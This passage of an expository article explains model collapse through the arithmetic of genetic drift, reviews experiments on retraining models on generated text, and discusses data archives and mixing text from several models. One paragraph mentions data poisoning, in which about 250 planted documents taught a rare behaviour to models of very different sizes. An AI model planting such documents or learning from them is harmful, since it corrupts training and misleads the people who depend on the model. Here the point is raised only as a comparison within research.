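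Sampling mostly removes rare forms. A form of frequency p is missing from a batch of n samples with probability (1 − p)^n, which is 12 per cent for "tarn", 1 per cent for "ditch" and practically zero for "pond". "Tarn" is more likely to be lost only because it is rarer. A missing form gets probability 0 in the next model and cannot come back.

The process stops only when one word is left. Seddik and colleagues prove that the chance of ending on a given word equals its starting probability, so out of 100 such lines, about 70 will end with only "pond", 20 with only "ditch" and 10 with only "tarn". In this example, their bounds place the expected time until one word is left between 14 and 176 generations. Their simulations suggest that this time grows in proportion to n, as the lower bound does.

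### One rare word

Suppose that the word "hibernaculum", the shelter where a newt spends the winter, occurs three times in a corpus of a million words, and that a model which reproduces its word frequencies writes a new corpus of the same size. The chance that the word is absent from the new corpus is (1 − 0.000003)^1,000,000, or about 5 per cent. There is also a 15 per cent chance that it appears exactly once, in which case it has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the next corpus generated this way. Taking into account every number of copies the first new corpus could contain, the chance that the word is gone by the second generation is 15 per cent.

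Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, give a formula for any number of generations. A word that occurred c times in the original corpus has disappeared by generation k with a probability of about e^(−c·g), where g is 1 for the first generation and each later g is 1 − e^(−g), calculated from the one before. The formula gives these chances that a word is still present:

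| Occurrences in the original corpus | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 3 | 95% | 40% | 6% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 99% | 44% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

Corpus size does not affect a rare form's chance of being lost, provided that every generation's corpus is the same size. A form that occurs three times in a million words is as likely to be lost as one that occurs three times in a billion.

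The word still occurs three times per corpus on average across all lines, however many generations have passed. Only 40 per cent of lines still have it after ten generations, so it must occur about seven times on average in those. In the few lines that keep it for a hundred generations, it must occur about 53 times on average. Similarly, when a village loses most of its surnames, more people share each of those that remain.

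A form has an even chance of having disappeared after a little under three generations for each time it occurs. Suresh and colleagues stress how slow this is, because a word that occurs a thousand times would probably last for more than 2,800 rounds of retraining. Seddik and colleagues call the collapse relatively fast. Both groups use the same mathematics but count different things. For a single word, n is the length of the whole corpus, while for the choice of the next word after a particular phrase, n is the number of times the phrase occurs, which may be a few dozen even in a very large corpus. A neural network shares what it learns between similar phrases, so it probably loses such choices more slowly than the formula predicts for each phrase alone.

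Phrases should therefore disappear before words do. Riis illustrates this with a model fitted to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, which predicts each word from the previous two and falls back on a shorter context when that pair is absent from its training data. In a loop of ten generations with 120,000 tokens each, rare word pairs disappear and the model falls back more often. Its sentences stay fluent but become more generic, even though most of the vocabulary remains.

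### From the Telephone game to model collapse

The mathematical identity with genetic drift predates today's language models. In the mid-2000s, *Utterance Selection Model of Language Change* gave equations for how a speaker's usage shifts in conversation. Their random part matched the equations for allele frequencies in a large Wright-Fisher population.

*Structural Drift* (Crutchfield and Whalen 2018, first circulated in 2010) models a chain of learners playing a formal version of the children's game Telephone. Each learner receives a string of symbols, infers a model of the process that produced it, and passes on a new string generated from that model. If the model is a biased coin, the chain reproduces the standard theory of neutral drift. Crutchfield and Whalen extend that theory by letting learners notice the order of the symbols as well as their frequencies. A string that strictly alternates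 between 0 and 1 has an H of 0.5, yet it never drifts, because every learner infers the same rule. Drift acts on choices left to chance, so if the same holds for text, a strict rule of grammar should outlast a rare synonym.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, made the problem widely known and named it "model collapse". They distinguish early collapse, in which a model starts to lose the rare parts of what it learned, from late collapse, in which its output varies little and bears little resemblance to the original data. They attribute both mainly to sampling error, which comes from learning from a finite sample, and treat the limits of networks and training methods as secondary. They show that even without those limits, training each model on the previous one's output must end in a single repeated outcome. This is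 fixation, the state in which one allele has replaced all the others, although their argument does not depend on genetics.

Their main experiment with language gave less clear-cut results than the theory. They took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, trained it further on Wikipedia text, had it continue every 64-token passage of that text, and trained the next model on the continuations. Over successive generations, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from 20 to 28. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and a value of 20 means the model does about as well as if it were guessing each token from 20 equally likely options. When they mixed 10 per cent of the original data into every generation's training set, performance declined only slightly.

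This experiment can't separate drift from other causes. The prompts were human text in every generation, and the program chose continuations by beam search, which looks for highly probable sequences and so disfavours rare forms, whereas the Wright-Fisher model samples without that bias.

Seddik and colleagues then proved the law for H, writing it in terms of 1 − H. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* draws the genetic parallel for words, but also needed a model of selection to explain its image generators. Riis adds that when model text replaces only a fraction, α, of the corpus, the expected share of a rare form is still unchanged, and the variance of the change is α² times what it would be if the same batch of text replaced the whole corpus. Text that stays in the corpus therefore slows drift, a point that critics of the genetic model take much further.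 Several groups derived these equations independently, so there is little doubt about the idealised loop, but whether real networks behave like it has to be tested by experiment.

### Predictions against experiments

A quantitative test requires a prediction calculated in advance. In *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025) calculated the time until a distribution loses its first item. Population genetics already had an exact formula, but the computation it required doubled with each additional item, making it impractical for large vocabularies.

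Benati and colleagues simplified the problem by treating each item's frequency as an independent random walk. In each generation, an item's frequency p changes by a random amount with variance p(1 − p)/n, where n is the amount of text per generation. This variance is close to p/n when the item is rare. For such a walk, the chance that the item has reached zero by generation t is known to be e^(−2np/t). Since np is the item's expected count, this agrees with the formula of Suresh and colleagues, in which g approaches 2/k after many generations. The chance that all the items are still present is the product of their chances of survival, and summing that product over time gives the mean time to the first extinction. Benati and colleagues prove that this mean equals the older exact result and grows in proportion to n.

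For 100 items and a million samples per generation, the formula predicted a first extinction after 46.40 generations. The average over 1,000 simulated runs was 45.62, with an uncertainty of about one generation.

The second test used a small neural network that learned to predict a sequence with 30 possible states. Benati and colleagues trained it on real sequences, then retrained it repeatedly on its own predictions until one state had dropped out. They did this from 100 random starts, which took 31,054 training runs, or about 310 generations per start. The observed spread of extinction times was statistically indistinguishable from the predicted one, and the formula had no adjustable constants. Rare states therefore disappeared as predicted in a trained network, not only in a simulation. A network with 30 states is still far simpler than a language model, and Benati and colleagues leave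 tests on larger systems to later work.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, ran the most direct test on text. Le trained trigram models, which use the same two-word context as Riis's, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and on *Moby-Dick*. Each generation's corpus had 30,000 tokens, a set share of them taken fresh from the book and the rest written by the previous model. For comparison, Le left out the model altogether and simply drew words at random according to their frequencies in the previous corpus. This baseline is pure drift with no adjustable constant. The measure was the share of the rare words (those outside the 1,000 commonest) that were still in the corpus, relative to the start. For Darwin, after twelve generations:

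| Fresh human text per generation | Rare words kept by the trigram models | Drift prediction | Rare words found in the fresh text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | – |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The prediction was never off by more than 0.03 in either book. The last column shows why a little human text helps so much. A tenth of a corpus contains only 15 per cent of the rare words, but the model's own text carries forward many that arrived in earlier generations. Without fresh human text, the writing was incoherent by the twelfth generation, as in "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept".

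A trigram model is little more than a table of frequencies, so it should follow a law about frequencies, but Le's results for a neural language model are mixed. Le repeated the OPT-125m experiment with random sampling and without human prompts, starting each generation from Meta's pretrained model. When 30 or 50 per cent of the text was fresh, drift predicted the final share of rare words to within 0.04. With no fresh text, the line kept 0.59 of its rare words after ten generations, although drift predicted 0.33.

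Le's explanation is that the pretrained model acts as a reserve outside the loop. It learned many rare words from its original training data, and every generation in this design starts from it. To test this, Le compared lines that restarted from the pretrained model with lines that carried their weights forward from one generation to the next, using research abstracts written after OPT's training and 30 per cent fresh text. The lines that restarted settled at a modest loss on rare words. The others lost more and were still declining when the experiment ended. This supports the idea of a reserve, which in genetic terms is a source of migrants that the simple model leaves out. However, in a separate test on invented facts, the lines that carried their weights forward retained far more, so the reserve does not fully explain where a model keeps knowledge.

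Gilestro tested the loop on images of handwritten digits. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and redraws images, learned thirty kinds of digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), some of them rare. Each later generation was a fresh copy of the network, trained only on digits drawn by the previous one. Within fifteen generations, the thirty kinds had become one blurred shape. When about 10 per cent of the digits in every generation were real, all thirty kinds survived.

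Drift alone does not explain the speed of that collapse, because Gilestro found that the autoencoder favours common shapes and so loses rare ones faster than sampling would. The benefit of real images is clearer, though it depends on what is measured. The diffusion experiments measured overall image quality rather than counting kinds, and the distance from the original images, on a standard metric, doubled in six rounds even when 90 per cent of the images were real.

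### How much human text keeps variety up

The same arithmetic shows what level of variety a line settles at when human text keeps coming in. Take Gilestro's set-up from the first section, with n samples of the previous model's output and r human samples in each generation, and let H\* be the heterozygosity of the human source, which does not change. Pick two of the pooled samples at random, with replacement. There are (n + r)² possible pairs:

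- in n + r of them, both picks are the same sample, so they cannot differ;
- in n(n − 1), they are two different samples of model text, which differ with probability H, the old model's heterozygosity;
- in the remaining r(2n + r − 1), at least one is human text, and they differ on average with probability H\*, because drift does not move the expected frequencies away from those of the source.

The new model's heterozygosity is the average over all the pairs:

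H(next) = [n(n − 1) H + r(2n + r − 1) H\*] / (n + r)²

The line has settled when H(next) equals H. Solving for that value gives Gilestro's formula:

H_eq = H\* · r(2n + r − 1) / (n + 2nr + r²)

When r is much smaller than n, this is close to H\* · 2r/(2r + 1), which does not depend on n. One human sample per generation keeps two thirds of the source's variety, ten keep 95 per cent and a hundred keep 99.5 per cent, whether the model contributes two hundred samples or two million.

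The ancestry of the samples explains why only the number of human samples matters. If we trace two samples back through the generations, at each step there is a chance of about 1/n that they descend from the same earlier sample, which makes them copies of each other, and a chance of about 2r/n that one of them came from a person. A larger n reduces both chances by the same factor, so the odds of reaching a human source before a common ancestor stay at 2r to 1.

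Gilestro's simulations, with 1,000 items and 200 model samples per generation, agreed with the formula to within half a per cent. Variety rises smoothly with r and never quite reaches that of the source, so there is no threshold at which a line becomes safe. Any required percentage of real data depends on how much loss is acceptable.

The rule describes where a line settles, but n determines how long that takes. Each generation closes about (2r + 1)/n of the gap between the current H and the final one. With ten human samples and n = 200, the gap halves in about seven generations. With n = 2 million, it halves in about 66,000. A line that large would lose almost no variety in fifty generations, even with no human samples. The rule is therefore most useful for small training sets, such as those for specialised models, and for rare contexts within large ones.

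Conservation biologists have used a similar rule for decades. *The One-Migrant-per-Generation Rule in Conservation and Management* (Mills and Allendorf, 1996) describes the rule of thumb that one migrant per generation into each subpopulation is enough to limit the loss of genetic variety, whatever the subpopulation's size. An animal brings two copies of each gene, so one migrant corresponds to r = 2 and keeps 80 per cent of the variety, while one text (r = 1) keeps 67 per cent. The missing fraction, 1/(2r + 1), is the F_ST among many separate lines that all draw on the same source.

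Mills and Allendorf concluded that one migrant per generation is a desirable minimum but may be too low for many natural populations. They suggested between one and ten. Vucetich and Waite (2000), in *Is one migrant per generation sufficient for the genetic management*, studied 44 animal populations whose numbers fluctuate, which makes their effective size much smaller than their head count. About 60 per cent would need more than ten immigrants per generation, and about a quarter more than twenty. Similar caution applies to text, because words from one document are not independent samples.

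Gilestro sees the same pattern in data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a training corpus. About 250 documents were enough to teach a rare behaviour to models of very different sizes, although the largest was trained on twenty times as much other text as the smallest. The parallel is suggestive, but the poisoning result concerns what a model learns in one round of training, while the formula concerns what a line of models keeps over many rounds.

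### The price of a single rare item

Ten human samples can preserve 95 per cent of a line's variety, as measured by H, the chance that two samples differ, even though almost every rare fact disappears. H depends mostly on common items, so a fact that makes up one sample in ten thousand adds almost nothing to it.

Whether such an item survives depends on how often it arrives. An item of frequency p appears in a batch of r human samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^r, which is close to 1 − e^(−rp). If r equals 1/p, this probability is 63 per cent per generation. Keeping a fact that occurs once in ten thousand samples therefore takes about ten thousand human samples in every generation. Gilestro treats this as a minimum, because a copy that arrives can still be lost in the next round of sampling.

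The two standards differ widely in Le's trigram models. With 10 per cent fresh text, a generation contained about 3,000 human tokens and 27,000 from the model. The line kept 49 per cent of the rare words, although the formula predicts that it will keep 99.98 per cent of the book's heterozygosity if every token counts as an independent sample.

Seddik and colleagues were much more pessimistic than Gilestro about mixing real and model text. They advise using far less generated text than real text, and the amount their formula allows grows only with the logarithm of the amount of real data. Their standard is stricter because it requires the probability of every word to stay close to its probability under the first model. Their advice also comes from an upper bound on the error, so it may overstate the danger. When they increased the amount of generated text in their simulations, the variety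 of the line hardly changed, but its frequencies moved further from the original.

Developers can preserve more of a topic's rare items by concentrating a limited supply of human text on that topic. Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and used the same number of real samples in two ways. When all the samples came from one topic, the line kept about half of that topic's rare items. When they were spread over all ten, it kept 7 per cent. A developer who wants a model to retain obscure amphibian biology needs human writing about amphibians, and ordinary web text will help little.

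The formula also treats the supply of human text as fixed. Le analyses what happens when people can ask an AI model instead of finding things out themselves. Suppose the effort of finding out a fact offsets 30 per cent of the value of knowing it, and model text passes a fact on correctly 90 per cent of the time. People then keep switching to the AI model until it is right only 70 per cent of the time, when the two options are equally worthwhile. At that point, about 19 per cent of the training text must come from people who found out the facts themselves, even if no fact ever changes. Le derived this from a theoretical model of identical, payoff-seeking people and has not tested it on real users, but it suggests that r may fall as AI models become more useful.

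### An isolated line, not a polluted one

All of this concerns drift inside a single lineage, which resembles a small, isolated population more than a native one that takes in foreign genes. Inbreeding is therefore a closer metaphor than hybridisation, even though models have no paired alleles. Wildcats are threatened by genes from outside, but a model line trained on its own output loses its rare forms because too little human text arrives, even if people call the corpus "polluted".

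Drift also makes separate models more different, whereas hybridisation makes populations more alike. If 100 developers each owned one of the 100 lines that began with "pond", "ditch" and "tarn", and never shared data, each model would produce only one word once every line had collapsed, giving it an H of 0. Pooled together, about 70 ponds, 20 ditches and 10 tarns would still give an H of 0.46, so F_ST would have risen from 0 to its maximum of 1. Drift in separate lines therefore cannot explain why chatbots from different companies might come to sound alike. That would take a shared source of text, a common ancestor or an exchange of output between the lines.

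## The case against: old text does not die and trainers choose what to keep

In the Wright-Fisher model, each generation disappears once the next has copied it. Newts and wildcats fit this assumption, because the parents die and only the gene copies in their young remain. Text fits it badly, because a web page from 2010 may well still be online or in an archive when a developer collects data for a new model. The developer also decides which pages to use. Critics of the genetic model argue that these two facts remove most of the danger.

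### Three ways to build the next corpus

Under replacement, each model learns only from text the previous model wrote. Under accumulation, each model learns from the original human text plus everything all earlier models wrote. A third regime also keeps all the text, but each model trains on a random sample of it of fixed size, since a developer's computing budget may not grow as fast as the web.

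Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the first two regimes. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. From each model they sampled a new dataset as large as the original. They then either replaced the old data with the new or added the new to the old, and trained the next model from scratch. Under replacement, the error on held-out stories rose over the rounds at every model size, and by the eighth round the largest model was producing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". Under accumulation, the error stayed level or fell.

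The accumulating models also had more training data, which might have explained the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues checked this by letting the replacement corpus grow at the same pace, still without old text. The models got worse more slowly but still got worse, so keeping the old text helps in itself.

TinyStories is an easy test, however. It uses a kindergarten child's vocabulary, so it has few rare words to lose, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote it, so even the "real" data came from models. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, the kind of image network that Gilestro used for digits, on 200,000 photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the decline without stopping it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but they no longer had glasses or other accessories, although every training set included the original photographs. Sampling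 cannot have removed glasses from data that still contained them, so the network itself must have been biased towards common features.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, repeated the comparison with larger models. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of people's requests with good answers. The models again collapsed under replacement but not under accumulation. They then tried the fixed-size sample in five settings, from fitting simple statistical distributions to training language models from scratch. The error ended up higher than under accumulation but lower than under replacement, and in most cases it levelled off. They regard even this as pessimistic, because new human text keeps arriving and engineers filter their data heavily.

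### Why the losses stop adding up

The arithmetic of drift also explains the difference between the regimes. Suppose copying is neutral, meaning a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data apart from sampling error. The corpus starts with n human samples, and in every round a model fitted to the whole corpus adds n more.

Count the human text as the first batch. When the k-th batch arrives, it makes up 1/k of the corpus. For an allele of frequency p, the frequency in the new batch differs from p by a random error with variance p(1 − p)/n. The corpus dilutes that error by a factor of k, so the variance of the corpus frequency is only p(1 − p)/(nk²). Heterozygosity falls on average by the sum of these variances over all the alleles. Since the sum of p(1 − p) is H itself,

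H(k) = (1 − 1/(nk²)) H(k − 1)

Under replacement, the factor is 1 − 1/n in every round. For n = 100, the two regimes give:

| Rounds of model text | Human share of the accumulated corpus | H kept under replacement | H kept under accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 9% | 90.4% | 99.4% |
| 100 | 1% | 36.6% | 99.4% |
| No limit | approaches 0 | 0% | 99.4% |

When text accumulates, the corpus permanently keeps more than 99 per cent of H. The total loss is about 0.645/n, because the series 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … sums to π²/6 − 1 ≈ 0.645. The human share of the corpus shrinks towards zero, but this does little harm because, under neutral copying, the model text carries nearly the same frequencies as the human text.

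Accumulation also keeps separate lines of models similar. If many developers start from the same human corpus and never exchange data, the F_ST among their models after 100 rounds is about 0.006 with accumulation, compared with 0.63 with replacement.

A rare word benefits even more from accumulation. "Hibernaculum", which began with three occurrences in a million words, survived in only 6 per cent of lines after a hundred generations of replacement. Under accumulation, those three occurrences stay in the corpus permanently. A model trained on a fixed sample of a million words has about a 5 per cent chance of missing the word if its share of the corpus has not changed, but the next model's sample can include it again. In this third regime, the corpus loses only about 1 per cent of H when n = 100. Each model has slightly less variety than the corpus, which fits the higher but stable error that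 Kazdan and colleagues measured.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed prediction error in a chain of linear regressions, which are formulas that predict a number from several inputs. Each regression generates the answers, plus some noise, that the next one learns from. Under replacement, the hundredth model has 100 times the error of the first. Under accumulation, the multiple is the same series as before, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

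Dey and Donoho (2024) showed in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* that this limit holds beyond linear regression, for a large family of standard statistical models that includes logistic regression and models built on the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions, provided that each batch is large. For a bell curve fitted repeatedly to accumulating data, starting from n human samples, Kazdan and colleagues give the share of the original variance that is never lost as sin(π/√n)/(π/√n), which is 98.4 per cent for n = 100. This share is the product of the factors 1 − 1/(nk²) for all k from 1 upwards, so it includes the small loss from drawing the human samples.

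Replacing old text need not cause collapse either, if the corpus grows quickly enough. Xu, He and Cheng (2025) calculated the growth needed in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*. When each model estimates an average from the previous model's output alone, the squared error is the sum of 1/n over all the rounds, where n is the size of each round's dataset. If the dataset doubles every round, the total stays below twice the error of the first estimate. If it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the total increases without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. This explains why Gerstgrasser and colleagues still saw decline when they let the replacement corpus grow. Meta's Llama models trained on 1.4, 2 and then 15 trillion tokens, which is fast enough, but such growth must end when the supply of text runs out.

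Text that stays in a corpus resembles a seed bank, the store of seeds that many annual plants leave dormant in the soil for years. If the seeds that sprout are on average g generations old, a line of descent passes through a growing plant in only one generation out of g. Two lines can share a parent only when both pass through plants in the same generation, which happens once in g² generations, so drift runs about g² times slower. Buried seeds eventually rot, which limits g, but the average age of the text in an accumulating corpus keeps rising, so drift keeps slowing down. The critics' arithmetic therefore refutes the assumption of non-overlapping generations, which a geneticist would not make for plants with seed banks, such as poppies.

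### Archives, checkpoints and the right to old text

The critics also argue that a model is easier to repair than a wild population. Breeders of Scottish wildcats have no clean population to return to, so they must reassemble the wildcat genome from fragments. A developer who notices that a model has lost something can go back to a dated archive of text or to a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of an earlier model's weights. Both are exact copies that don't wear out with use. Le's experiments showed the benefit of going back, since lines that restarted from a pretrained model kept more of their rare words.

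Developers can also remove model text from a corpus, which may help more than adding human text. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma model on mixtures of human and model-written examples. With about a thousand human examples or fewer, adding roughly a thousand model-written ones improved the result. With more human examples than that, model text almost always did harm, and removing all of it sometimes helped more than doubling the human data. The number of human examples explained 59 per cent of the variation in error, and their proportion on its own explained 34 per cent. According to Gilestro's formula, only the number should matter, but the formula describes variety after many generations of neutral copying, whereas this experiment measured prediction error after one round.

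Filtering does depend on telling human-written text from model-generated text, or at least good text from bad. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* reports that retraining on model output does not cause collapse if a person or a better model checks that output, so trainers may not need to tell the two kinds of text apart.

An archive cannot supply anything new. Text from before 2022 contains no words coined since then and nothing about the fiftieth wildcat released in the Cairngorms in 2026. It also records the usage of its own time, so a model that relies on it will write increasingly dated prose. Wang, Niu and Li (2026) proved in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* that if the human text in every round comes from the same unrepresentative source, successive models converge on that source and not on the truth. An archive is such a source,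 and it moves further from current usage every year. Seed vaults have a similar weakness, because a stored variety does not evolve resistance to a disease that appears later.

Not everyone has an archive, either. The article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology compares text from before 2022 with steel from before the first nuclear explosions, which makers of sensitive radiation detectors sought because it was free of fallout. Companies that collected text early hold a clean supply, and so do those that run e-mail, messaging and spell-checking services. A company that starts collecting now cannot easily get clean text, partly because anyone can change the date stamp on a file.

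The article therefore proposes a "data trustee", which it likens to a bio-bank, to store the remaining old text, continue to collect text that is verifiably human, and give newcomers access. Users would pay fees into a fund that shares the money with contributors, much as an international treaty does for plant genetic resources. Existing law offers newcomers less help. Under European competition law, they would have to show that the holder of the data dominates its market and abuses that position by refusing access without good reason. Such cases are slow, and holders can cite copyright, trade secrets or privacy in their defence.

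The proposal would create a single store that hackers could target to steal private data or deliberately contaminate the text. Critics of the collapse story also doubt that the leading developers need such a store. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that those companies have already collected clean text. This answers the fear that AI as a whole will run out of it, but also supports the lawyers' point about newcomers.

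### When model text has a lasting error

Accumulation works in the calculations above because the errors in model text are random and average out, but errors may also all point the same way. Suppose that every model writes a certain rare word 10 per cent less often than its training text does. When the k-th batch joins the corpus, the word's share falls by a factor of 1 − 0.1/k. The losses now shrink as 1/k instead of 1/k², so their sum grows without limit. The word keeps 81 per cent of its original share after 10 rounds, 66 per cent after 100 and half after about 1,500. Accumulation still slows the decline greatly, since replacement would leave 35 per cent after 10 rounds and almost nothing after 100, but it never stops it.

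Fresh human text stops the word's decline, but at a level below the original. Suppose people write a tenth of every new batch, and each model uses the word 0.9 times as often as its training data does. If s is the word's frequency relative to human writing, it settles where s = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × s, which gives s ≈ 0.53. However large the corpus becomes, the word will appear about half as often as people use it.

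Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, proved a general version of this for linear regression. They mix human examples with synthetic examples whose answers follow a slightly wrong rule, and they let the whole dataset grow while the synthetic share stays fixed. When there are many more examples than inputs, the error of the trained model is approximately

σ²d/N + f²c²

where N is the number of examples, d the number of inputs, σ² the noise in the answers, f the synthetic share and c² the gap between the wrong rule and the right one. More data shrinks the first term to nothing and leaves the second untouched. Beyond some point, larger datasets no longer close the gap to a model trained on human data alone.

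By this formula, if σ² and c² are both 1, a synthetic share of 10 per cent becomes the main source of error once the dataset has more than 100 examples per input, and a share of 1 per cent does so above 10,000. Dohmatob and colleagues are right that even 1 per cent prevents the error from vanishing, but a developer might never collect enough data to notice.

According to their analysis, giving synthetic examples less weight does not solve the problem. With plenty of human data, the best weight for the synthetic examples approaches zero, so the developer might as well delete them. This agrees with what Kazdan and colleagues found when they had more than a thousand human examples.

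Experiments by Dohmatob and colleagues partly support their theory. Small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits reached a plateau when some of their labels came from another network. For language, the researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on children's stories, had it write new stories from the same openings, and mixed these with the originals. Moderate amounts of synthetic text made later models improve more slowly as the dataset grew. They expected the plateau itself to appear at larger dataset sizes.

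The conflict with the π²/6 result is smaller than it looks. In the regressions of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the model's error comes from its finite training set, so larger batches make the synthetic answers more accurate. Dohmatob and colleagues hold the inaccuracy fixed however much data there is, and they analyse only a single round of training. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about whether a model's errors shrink as its training data grows.

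Wang and colleagues assume that they do fade. In their model, new human text and new model text arrive in every round, and all of it accumulates. They prove that the models converge on the true distribution, at a speed that depends on whichever is smaller, the exponent that describes how fast the learner improves with purely human data or the human share of each round's new text. For a learner whose error falls as one over the square root of the amount of data, the exponent is 0.5. If at least half of each batch is human, the guaranteed error halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples (apart from a logarithmic correction at exactly half). If only a tenth is human, the exponent drops to 0.1, and halving the guaranteed error takes 1,024 times as many rounds, which makes the guarantee close to useless in practice.

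*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) examines which properties a model needs for accumulation to work. Its positive result applies to models fitted by choosing the settings that make their training data most probable, which is the standard way to fit a language model. The main condition is smoothness, meaning that a small change in the settings makes only a small change in the output. If this condition holds, all the models in a long series stay close to the truth with high probability, even as the human share of the data approaches zero. Each batch has to grow only with a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds.

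Without smoothness, accumulation can fail at the second model. In Barzilai and Shamir's counterexample, the real data consists of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first model fits them almost perfectly, but it also assigns a tiny probability to numbers between 2 and 3, so a batch it generates has roughly a one-in-five chance of including one. Some of the available models have an extremely narrow spike that can sit anywhere in that range. Placing the spike on the stray number makes that number so probable that it outweighs all the ordinary data, so the second model puts far too much weight there even though the real data is still in the corpus.

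Barzilai and Shamir built the example to be extreme, and they doubt that this kind of collapse can happen without such jumps. They also think neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately. The counterexample still disproves the claim that keeping old data is always enough. It has no parallel in neutral drift, because the harm comes from a new error that spreads, whereas drift only removes things.

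### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Researchers who agree on an experiment's results may still disagree about whether its models collapsed. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Three require error on real data to rise, whether catastrophically, by any amount, or without limit. Under four others, a model collapses when its variety shrinks to nothing, when whole groups of content vanish or blur together, when rare content disappears, or when it produces content that was never in the real data. Under the last, collapse occurs when additional data no longer brings the usual improvement.

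The group that coined the phrase "Model Autophagy Disorder" trained an image generator on faces, adding its output to the data in each round. Their graph shows the error doubling by the fifth round and then levelling off. The group called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off in the same graph as evidence against collapse.

Even a single calculation can meet one definition but not another. Xu and colleagues follow lines of bell curves under replacement, in which each model estimates only the spread of the previous one's output. The average squared error grows without limit, even though the spread shrinks towards zero in almost every line. A few lines with enormous spread account for the average, as a few lines with many copies did for "hibernaculum".

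The choice of definition largely settles the verdict on accumulation:

| What "collapse" means | Does accumulation prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Error rises without limit | Yes, in most settings tested; Barzilai and Shamir give artificial exceptions |
| Error rises at all | Often not; in the regressions of Gerstgrasser and colleagues it rises by up to 64.5 per cent |
| Variety shrinks to nothing | Yes, if copying is neutral |
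| Rare content disappears | Only in part; the face generator stopped producing glasses |
| More data stops helping | No, if model text has a lasting error and a fixed share, as Dohmatob and colleagues assume |

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that even if new text replaced old, as the genetic model assumes, the roughly one quadrillion tokens of public text would let developers train trillions of models before total collapse became a concern. The calculation is sound for total collapse, but we can infer little from it about rare forms, because a word's survival under replacement depends on how many times it occurs, not on the size of the corpus.

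The critics nearly agree with their opponents about rare content. Schaeffer and colleagues expect that models will not become useless and that error will not grow without limit, but they also expect some rare content to be lost. They cannot tell how much or how quickly, and they warn that the loss may fall hardest on marginalised groups, whose ways of writing are often rare.

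## Whether text from other models widens or narrows what a model learns

Both the drift calculations and the critics' replies follow a single line of models, in which each model trains on text from its predecessors and perhaps from people. But the web also holds text from competitors' models, and developers deliberately add more of it to their training data. If we treat each model as a population and other models' text as migration, the calculations used for newt ponds and wildcats apply here too.

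### Three predictions from gene flow

A model that learns only from its own output loses variety by drift, and separate lines of such models grow apart. If several different models learn from a shared pool of their output, each keeps or gains variety because the others supply words and facts it lacked, but the models also become more alike. If one model with a narrower range supplies all the others and learns from none of them, the others may gain variety at first, as the native population did under one-way flow. Eventually they have only that model's range and no longer differ from it or from one another.

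| Source of a model's new text | Variety within the model | Difference between models | Parallel in nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own output | Falls | Rises | Isolated ponds |
| Several different models | Holds steady or rises | Falls | Ponds that exchange newts |
| One dominant, narrower model | May rise, then falls to the donor's level | Falls to zero | Endless escapes from a uniform farmed stock |

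Text from other models widens what a model learns only if those models have learned different things. Gilestro gives a formula for the chance that at least one of N models still holds a rare item. If each model holds it with probability q, and the correlation between models is ρ, the chance is ρq + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − q)^N). For example, if five models each hold a fact with probability 0.3, independently of one another, the chance that at least one holds it is 83 per cent. If the correlation is 0.8, because they all learned from much the same pages, the chance is 41 per cent.

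The fact must also reach the recipient. Gilestro proves that a model trained on a mixture of several parents' output is no more likely to receive a very rare item than one trained on a single parent picked at random. Mixing makes the item more likely to be somewhere in the training data, but dilutes it by the same factor. Suppose three models out of ten know a fact and mention it once in 100,000 samples. A recipient that takes 10,000 samples has about a 3 per cent chance of seeing the fact, whether it trains on the mixture or a single parent. If the three models mention it once in 1,000 samples, the chance is 95 per cent with the mixture and 30 per cent with the single parent. Using several parents should therefore help preserve moderately rare items but do almost nothing for the rarest.

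### Two models that read each other's output

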